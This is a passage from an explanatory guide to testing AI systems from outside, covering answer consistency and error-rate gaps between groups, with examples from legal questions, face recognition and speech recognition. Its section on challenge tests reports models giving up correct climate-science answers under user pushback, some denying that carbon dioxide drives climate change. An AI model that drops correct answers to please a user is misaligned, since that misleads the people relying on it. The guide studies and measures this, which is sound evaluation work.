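At a 99% success rate, the objection is nearly right for a task that someone repeats five times, because pass^5 must be between 95% and 99%. It is wrong for a complaint that the grocer receives a hundred times a month. An assistant with a 99% chance of success on every kind of complaint would have a 37% chance of handling all hundred correctly. Another with the same overall success rate could handle 99% of the kinds of complaint correctly every time and fail every time on the rest. The agents tested in 2026 mostly succeed in well under 80% of runs, so for them the success rate alone is a poor guide to either number.

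## Measuring whether the answers agree

The measures so far compare grades, so two runs that both fail count as agreeing, even if one reply offers half the money and the other denies that the order exists. To find out whether customers get the same answer, the tester has to compare the answers themselves, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

### Ten answers to one complaint

A customer writes that a box of eggs arrived broken. In ten runs, the assistant offers a full refund six times, a voucher three times and nothing once.

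| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Pairwise agreement | (15 + 3 + 0) ÷ 45 | 40% |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| Chance-corrected agreement | (0.40 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) | 0.03 |

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of answer pairs that match. In the opening example, the refunds make 15 matching pairs and the vouchers make 3. *Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if all ten are the same and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ.

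The share of the most common answer is the easiest measure to explain, but it ignores how the other answers divide. If the other four replies had all been vouchers, the share would still be 60%, while pairwise agreement would rise to 47% and entropy would fall to 0.67. Both the share and entropy overstate consistency when there are few runs. For an assistant that chooses between two answers by tossing a coin, the share averages 75% with two runs and 62% with ten, although the true figure is 50%. Pairwise agreement averages 50% for this assistant with any number of runs, so it is the safest choice for comparing tests of different sizes.

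Some answers would match even if the assistant paid no attention to the complaint. Suppose that over the whole test set it offers a refund in 50% of runs, a voucher in 30% and nothing in 20%. Two replies drawn at random from this mix match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure from 1971, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

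The observed agreement for a whole test set is the average over all cases. The table applies the formula to the eggs alone, and the result is barely better than chance.

Kappa can also be low for a consistent assistant. If an assistant grants every kind of complaint 99% of the time, 98% of pairs of answers to the same complaint agree, but so do 98% of pairs drawn at random from all its answers, and kappa is 0. With two possible answers, kappa equals the intraclass correlation, apart from small-sample differences, so it rises when the test mixes very different cases. Testers should therefore report kappa next to the plain agreement figure.

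Average accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran open-weight models from 2024 five times each on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B changed by just 2.3 percentage points between runs, but only 54% of its pairs of answers matched, so it was getting different questions right each time. (The printed *SCORE* formula counts every pair twice, so anyone who copies it needs to halve the result.) Answers agreed less on harder questions. On a set of mathematics problems, 85% of answers at the easiest level were identical in all runs, compared with 30% at the hardest.

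Answers can also agree perfectly because a commercial service may store a reply and return it again. Partly for this reason, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) tested mainly open-weight models in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. An outside tester who gets ten replies that match word for word at normal settings should suspect that the service is returning a stored reply.

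### Grouping free text by meaning

Real replies rarely match word for word. The six replies that offered a refund for the eggs might use six different wordings, and a program that compares text would count ten different answers. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to find made-up answers, deals with this in three steps:

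1. Ask the question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten replies at temperature 1.
2. Group the replies by meaning. A second model judges whether one reply implies another, given the question, and then whether the second implies the first. If both are true, the replies go into the same group. The program compares each new reply with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
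3. Calculate the entropy of the groups instead of the wordings.

The original version weights each reply by its probability, which a black-box tester can't see. Farquhar and colleagues also give a version that uses only the number of replies in each group, and it worked about as well. In the egg example, grouping the replies by meaning reduces the entropy from 2.30 to 0.90.

The result depends on how finely the second step divides the replies. "We will refund the eggs in full within five days" implies "We will refund the eggs in full", but the reverse is not true. If two of the six refund replies mention the five days and form their own group, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. Farquhar and colleagues show a real case in which a model was asked when a television service was launched. It sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, and the method wrongly treated the model as unsure.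 The tester should decide in advance which differences matter to a customer and check a sample of the groups by hand.

Long replies need an extra step, because two accounts of the same order may mention different facts without contradicting each other. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions. For each claim, they averaged the entropy of the answers across its questions.

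High semantic entropy is a fairly good sign of error. The usual score for an error detector is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the probabilities of the wordings. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

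Later work found that semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that varied between runs from errors that had the same meaning in all 15 samples and in the model's low-temperature answer. On four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of zero and so looks at least as safe as a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that their method does not cover errors a model has learned from its training data.

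### Unstable answers to legal questions

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) applied the simplest repeat test to hard decisions. They took 500 US federal appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the tested models less likely to recognise it. The researchers sent each resulting question 20 times to three models at temperature 0, and asked in a follow-up message which of the two parties should win.

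| Model | Questions with both answers in 20 runs | Runs that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These models date from 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. The first column also depends on the number of runs. If a model picks the less likely party 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 runs will pick the other party, so the true shares are probably higher than the column shows.

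Most of the instability was specific to one model. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce but fewer than 5% of the total. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently in different runs. But a litigant's result should not depend on which run they happen to get. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a child custody matter by tossing a coin.

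Stability is also a poor guide to agreement with the court. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable model, but 47% of its runs favoured the side that had lost. Only 53 questions got mixed answers, too few to account for all the disagreement, so Claude must have sided against the court in all 20 runs on at least 37% of the questions. This does not prove that it was wrong, since the judges had disagreed too.

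### Rewording the question

Customers don't all describe broken eggs in the same words, so the tester also needs to change the input in ways that should not affect the answer. Before doing that, the tester should measure how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.

Suppose the assistant grants the refund 70% of the time with each of two wordings. Two replies will match 58% of the time whether they answer the same wording or different ones, so the rewording has had no effect, even though replies to different wordings often disagree. If the rates are instead 90% and 50%, two replies to the same wording match 66% of the time on average, and two replies to different wordings match 50% of the time. The difference of 16 points comes from the wording. With two possible answers, this difference always equals the squared difference between the rates, here (0.9 − 0.5)².

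Nalbandyan and colleagues asked models the same questions using ten different prompts. They excluded one prompt because it greatly reduced every model's accuracy. It required a reply of only a single letter, which probably stopped models from working through the question first. A prompt like this changes the task as well as the wording, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence of inconsistency. Across the other nine prompts, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model.

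For multiple-choice questions, they also moved the correct option to each position in turn. Depending only on the order of the options, an evaluator could report that Llama 3.1 405B was 1 point or 12 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B. A tester who shuffles options should compare the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because otherwise a model that always picks "A" will look perfectly consistent.

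Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. One common way of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without using a full reply. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model graded Gemma's full replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open-weight models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

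Rule-based grading can work as well as a model grader if the rules are good enough. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions and found as little sensitivity to wording as they did with the model grader. Measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on the grader.

Individual answers can still vary when the averages are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template, ranging from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The replies to the other questions must have changed between right and wrong, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. The average is therefore useful for choosing between two models, but it doesn't show whether a customer who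 sends one complaint in one wording would get an equally good answer with another wording.

Hua and colleagues give more weight to Fleiss' kappa, which was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the six benchmarks individually and 0.81 when they were pooled. The pooled value was higher because combining easy and hard benchmarks lowered the agreement expected by chance, not because the answers were more consistent.

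### Negations and probabilities

Other changes to the input should alter the answer in a known way. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), proposes such tests for answers that people cannot easily verify, such as forecasts. These tests are a form of metamorphic testing, as is checking a route by swapping its start and destination.

The simplest change is to negate the question. The tester asks in one conversation whether it is true that the customer is entitled to a refund, and in another whether it is true that the customer is not entitled to one. The answers should be opposite. If the tester used only the first question, on customers who are all owed refunds, an assistant that always answers yes would get a perfect score. Asking whether a statement is true works better than asking "Am I not entitled to a refund?", because people disagree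 about what "yes" means in reply to a negative question.

With probabilities, the tester can also measure the size of the contradiction. Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that an order will arrive by six o'clock and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Whatever the true chance is, the two errors together come to at least 15 points, so at least one estimate is off by 7.5 points or more. Other rules work in the same way:

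- The chance of arrival by eight o'clock can't be lower than the chance of arrival by six.
- The chance that an order is both late and damaged can't be higher than the chance that it is late.
- The chances of "late and damaged" and "late but undamaged" must add up to the chance of "late".

Random variation can break these rules too. If the estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single pair of answers that adds up to 115% is weak evidence of inconsistency. If the tester asks each question ten times, the sum of the two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and an excess of 15 points is hard to explain by chance. The tester should ask the questions in separate conversations, since an assistant that can see its first estimate may adjust the second to fit.

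Passing these checks doesn't make an estimate accurate. If an assistant gives an order a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of not arriving on time, its answers are coherent, even if only a third of such orders arrive on time.

### Answers abandoned under challenge

A customer may also reply "I don't think that's right". This gives the assistant no new information, so a correct answer should stay the same. A tendency to agree with the user instead is called *sycophancy*.

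In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a republished UN News story, the researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented invented evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some models even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a news story in Ukrainian, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

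Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. That share excludes answers that never changed. Disagreement always came first, and an answer that had already changed could not change again, so the figure doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive than false evidence. To compare the three kinds of pressure, a tester would have to use each one in a fresh conversation.

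The results may also hide large differences between models. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report doesn't break down this experiment's results by model. Illingworth then tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and reports that only one of them gave way. The test was small, but it suggests that the finding that "every model gave way" doesn't reliably predict how a particular product will behave.

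A challenge test needs two comparisons. The first is with a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again", because some answers were right by luck and would change without any pressure. The second is between challenges to right answers and challenges to wrong ones. An assistant that never changes its answers would pass a test that challenged only right ones, but it would also fail to correct its mistakes.

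| Imaginary assistant | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to anyone | 60% | 60% |
| Never reconsiders | 0% | 0% |
| Checks again | 5% | 60% |

Simply disagreeing with the assistant is the fairest of the three challenges. If a customer presents a convincing but invented policy document that the assistant cannot check, the assistant may be making a reasonable mistake by changing its answer.

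The UNESCO report also tested translation, which should not change the answer to a scientific question. Models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same, models must on average have answered at least about one in ten correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other.

### What disagreement proves

When Nalbandyan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B who was on the $500 bill, it chose William McKinley with one prompt and Benjamin Franklin with another. Even without knowing the correct answer, a tester can be sure that at least one of these is wrong.

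This reasoning gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a question has one right answer, then at most the share of the most common answer can be right. In the case of the eggs, at least 40% of the replies must be wrong, whatever the grocer's policy is. A tester who has only the pairwise agreement can use a weaker rule. Each pair that disagrees contains at least one wrong answer, so

error rate ≥ (1 − pairwise agreement) ÷ 2

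Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched in 54% of pairs, so it must have been wrong at least 23% of the time. Qwen2 7B's answers matched in 92.5% of pairs, which puts its minimum error rate under 4%. But Nalbandyan and colleagues describe its accuracy as low, and it was the smallest model they tested. The real error rate can be far above the minimum, and agreement sets no upper limit on it.

The rule also requires that the question have only one right answer, so it does not apply to the split court decisions, where a lawyer could defend either result. For the grocer, the tester should check that the policy allows only one answer. If it lets staff choose between a refund and a voucher, different replies may treat customers unequally even though none of them is wrong.

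### When the same mistake comes back every time

Pinhanez and colleagues measured how often repeated answers are wrong. They asked each question in a general-knowledge test ten times and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% |
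| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% |

At the lower temperature, Llama 3.3 70B answered nearly every question consistently, but almost one in five of those consistent answers was wrong. About 95% of the questions it got wrong were ones it got wrong consistently, compared with about a quarter for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Repeating the questions would therefore have exposed most of the smaller model's errors but almost none of the larger model's.

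At a higher temperature, agreement between runs is better evidence that an answer is right, because the answer stayed the same despite more randomness. For Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature increased the share of consistent answers that were right from 81% to 94%, but the model then answered only 11% of the questions consistently. Testers can use a higher temperature to look for doubtful answers, as long as they exclude those runs from the product's failure rate.

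Other measurements vary with the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical replies in all ten runs for about 12% of its made-up answers. An outside tester can't use its remedy, which is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many repeated errors as the small ones, or slightly more.

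All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but the pattern may persist. In the business tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra was among the most consistent models and still failed 147 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs. The test recorded only success or failure, so the model may not have made the same mistake each time.

The tester should therefore not use the most common answer as an answer key, since this would count repeated mistakes as correct. Disagreement between answers already reveals many of the unstable errors, so people can spend more of their checking time on cases where all the answers agree. If they check a random sample of 300 such cases and find no mistakes, the error rate across all such cases is probably below 1%.

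A second model can help a tester choose what to check first. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a mistake, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Their detector uses the second model's internal activity, but a black-box tester can send it the same questions and look for answers that differ. But agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In the legal test, pairs of models agreed in 70% to 79% of comparisons, although no model agreed with the courts in more than 54% of runs.

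## Comparing error rates between groups of people

Some repeated mistakes fall mainly on one group, as when assistant C always refused the same six second-language customers. To measure this, the tester needs cases where both the correct answer and the person's group are known. They can use real records, recruit volunteers who state their own group, or write realistic cases. Real records give the most natural mix of cases, but the "correct answer" in them may be a past human decision. If that decision was unfair, a system that copies it will appear to make no errors.

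### Four measures that can disagree

Imagine a system that decides applications for a housing grant, where a positive result is an approval.

| Measure | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Eligible people refused ÷ all eligible people | People lose something they are owed |
| False positive rate | Ineligible people approved ÷ all ineligible people | Money goes to people who should not get it |
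| Selection rate | People approved ÷ all applicants | Access to the grant, whatever the reason for the decision |
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate ÷ the most favoured group's | Unequal access, in relative terms |

The harm from an error depends on what a positive result means. In a police face search, a positive is a match, so a false positive can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

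Suppose the tester sends applications from 1,000 eligible people in each of two groups. The system approves 980 in the first group and 920 in the second. The impact ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.98, or 0.94, which looks close to equal. But the system wrongly refuses 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second, so wrongful refusals are four times as common in the second group. When a system approves nearly everyone, the impact ratio stays close to 1 even if the system refuses one group several times as often as the other. When approvals are rare, the ratio can be far below 1 even if the refusal rates are nearly equal. If a hiring tool shortlists 2% of one group and 1% of another, the impact ratio is 0.5, although the rejection rates are 98% and 99%.

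The measures can also conflict when a larger share of one group is eligible. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group are eligible and 50% in the other. The system refuses 5% of eligible people and approves 5% of ineligible people in each group. The error rates are equal, but the system approves 77% of the first group and 50% of the second, so the impact ratio is 0.65. To raise the ratio to 1, it would have to refuse more eligible people in the first group or approve more ineligible people in the second.

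A tester who trusts the answer key should give more weight to error rates than to selection rates. Selection rates are more useful when nobody knows the correct answers or when the answers come from decisions that may have been unfair.

### Face recognition: the US tests

Face recognition software scores how similar two photos are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

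NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, using photos the developers cannot see. Grother lists "black box" among the features of these benchmarks in a talk about them. In 2019, NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the current tests measure these differences. To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes). To measure misses, it compares medium-quality airport immigration photos with good portraits of the same people.

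NIST separates the two errors partly because they have different causes. Misses depend heavily on photo quality, so poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person, can create a gap between groups. False matches differ between groups even with excellent photos, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups, so better cameras would do little to reduce these differences. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

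Even a very low false match rate can produce a substantial chance of error when a system makes many comparisons. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that 0.1% is still very low. This is a reasonable point about unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but a police search makes one comparison for every photo in the database. If each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 180,000 photos has a 16% chance of at least one false match. At four in a million, the chance is 51%. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure searches directly.

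### Face recognition: the UK police tests

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), compares error rates between groups for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which police use to search the Police National Database. NPL took photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, who stated their own ethnicity and gender, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly between women and men from three ethnic groups. The database held another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

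With no threshold, the software ranked the right photo first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates for people who are not in the database. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Group | Misses at 0.90 | False positives at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.1% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 3.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
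| Asian men | 1.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives for any group. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

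NPL points out that a false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photo is wrongly returned, not the unknown person in the search photo. The person wrongly returned usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo. A missed match has little effect on either person, though it may leave a crime unsolved.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The lower rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so the true ratio could be very different, but the gap of nearly 10 points is much more certain. At a setting of 0.70, the ratio falls below 5 but the gap grows to 57 points. It is safer to report both rates than only the ratio or the gap.

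Choosing a threshold is a policy decision. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the change a month later because the share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. The drop alone doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. On NPL's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the correct match rate by only about 7 percentage points. Either many of the lost leads were false, or real police photos score much lower than NPL's. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

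The people police search for also affect who appears in the results. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in the figures NPL used, and white men 69%. If searches followed that pattern, Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, and white men 29%. If police searched equally for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% and white men 4%.

Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions of its software have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police are moving to a different company's algorithm instead. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on that algorithm's own scale. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using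 facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027, as proven to be "without bias". It also promises that police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias.

The evidence does not fully support the phrase "without bias", although NPL's result is impressive. The test photos were mostly good, and the police database holds over 19 million photos, about 100 times as many as the test used. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that auditors found officers uploading blurred photos and photos with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

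The false alert rate for live face recognition, which scans passers-by, depends heavily on the denominator. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts by the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts but 0.0003% of the faces scanned. To compare groups, a tester would also need to know how many people in each group walked past the cameras. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

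### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems processed sound rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar.

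Later studies tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Graham and Roll (2024) found that it was more accurate for native than for non-native English accents. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. These errors were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do. An invented sentence in one transcript out of a hundred barely changes the average word error rate, but 38% of the invented passages were harmful, for example because they added violence. A tester should therefore compare groups on severe errors as well as on average error rates. All of these systems date from before 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

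### How many cases each group needs

Suppose the grocer's assistant really fails 5% of first-language customers and 8% of second-language customers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent cases in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the 80% chance. Here *n* is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.03², or about 1,055.

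| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 73 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |

Repeated runs help only a little. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, ten runs of a case give about as much information as 1.8 independent results, so the tester would still need about 580 cases per group. NPL's results show the same effect. The 60 Black women in its test account for roughly 590 searches, and NPL reports a standard error of 2.6 points for their 9.9% false positive rate, compared with about 1.2 points if the searches were independent.

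A random sample of the population contains few members of small groups. If a group makes up 4% of customers, the tester needs about 26,000 random cases to include 1,055 of its members. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by drawing a fixed number from each group. The tester then has to weight the groups by their real size to get an overall failure rate. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues compare stratified sampling with Neyman sampling, which gives more queries to groups that are larger or have more variable results. Neyman sampling gives the most precise estimate of an average, but the tester must already know how variable each group's results are.

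Comparing combinations of groups quickly increases the number of cases needed. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, and 1,055 cases for each comes to 25,320. With 55 people per group and one result each, a tester could reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate only from one of about 23% or more. Using one case in several comparisons reduces the number needed somewhat. For example, an answer about a Black woman counts towards both the rate for women and the rate for Black people. De Vos and colleagues found that sharing answers between audits generally helped. Planning all the queries together sometimes made the results worse as the number of attributes grew, probably because dividing queries equally among combinations assigns many to very small groups.

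Whether a test can detect a difference in error rates between groups depends mostly on the number of errors. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a 2023 NPL test of the Metropolitan Police's live system, which produced eight false positives at medium thresholds and no significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, with more false positives, the difference became significant. Eight errors are usually too few to show a difference. With two groups of equal size, even a 7–1 split is not significant, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 7% of the time.

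### Correcting for many comparisons

Nine groups make 36 pairs. If a tester ran 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Tests of pairs that share a group are not independent, which lowers the chance, but it stays above 50%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0014. This roughly doubles the number of cases needed to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one, to about 2,200 per group. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 36, the next with 5% ÷ 35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

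NPL did not correct its p-values for multiple comparisons, writing that such methods "were not needed". It made 12 main comparisons for the Cognitec software, six for misses and six for false positives, and five were significant at the 5% level. Four of these remain significant under Holm's method: ethnicity for both kinds of error, Black women against Black men for false positives, and age for false positives. The overall difference in false positives between women and men (p = 0.025) is no longer significant. NPL's main conclusions therefore still hold after the correction.

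A tester can also avoid much of the problem by naming a few important comparisons in advance. The tester can then check any surprising gap among the other groups in a new test with new cases.

### Showing that a gap is small

A test may find no significant difference between groups because it is too small to detect one. NPL still counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. At a threshold of 2,010, the Idemia algorithm had a false positive rate of 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers, with standard errors of 1.4 and 0.9 points. The differences between ethnic groups were not significant. But the gap was 3.1 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 0.9²) = 1.7, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 6 points. An interval this wide is not evidence that the rates are equal. NPL's main finding for this algorithm doesn't depend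 on the significance criterion, because that finding concerns thresholds at which there were no errors.

In an *equivalence test*, the tester assumes that the gap between groups is too large unless there is enough evidence that it is small. Before the test, they choose the largest acceptable gap, such as 5 points. They then calculate a 90% interval for the gap and conclude that it is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end. In the Idemia example, the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8 points, so the test fails to show equivalence, and only a larger sample can settle the question.

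If two groups both have a true failure rate of 5%, a tester needs about 900 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 3 points. To have the same chance of showing that the gap is under 1 point, the tester needs over 8,000 cases per group.

If a group has no errors, the tester can use the upper bound for zero failures. In NPL's test, none of the 60 Black women had a false positive at Idemia's best thresholds. If different photos of the same woman tend to give the same result, it is safer to use the number of women, 60, as the sample size, and up to 4.9% of Black women could still be prone to false positives.

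### Estimates for small groups

Suppose the assistant fails 6% of customers overall but 3 of the 20 in one small group, or 15%. Three failures could easily be bad luck, but replacing 15% with 6% would throw away the evidence. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average:

estimate = (failures in the group + *m* × overall rate) ÷ (cases in the group + *m*)

The number *m* depends on how much the groups' true rates differ. If the rates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, *m* is 50, and the estimate for the small group is (3 + 3) ÷ 70, or 8.6%. A group with 60 failures in 400 cases also has an observed rate of 15%, but its estimate is 14% because it has many more cases.

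Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average and prevents small groups from filling both ends of a ranking by chance. But it will also understate a real problem in a small group, so testers should report the raw error count next to the estimate and treat a high count as a reason to test more cases from that group.

More elaborate models estimate the error rate for a group such as Black women from the separate rates for Black people and for women. These estimates can be wrong when the difference between women and men varies by race, as it did in the Cognitec results. At 0.80, false positives were much more common for Black women than for Black men, but somewhat less common for Asian women than for Asian men.

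### Missing and guessed group labels

Outside testers who write their own cases know which group each one represents. Those who use real records often find the label missing, and some guess it from a name, photo or postcode. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the failures,

measured gap = true gap × (share of people labelled B who are really B − share labelled A who are really B)

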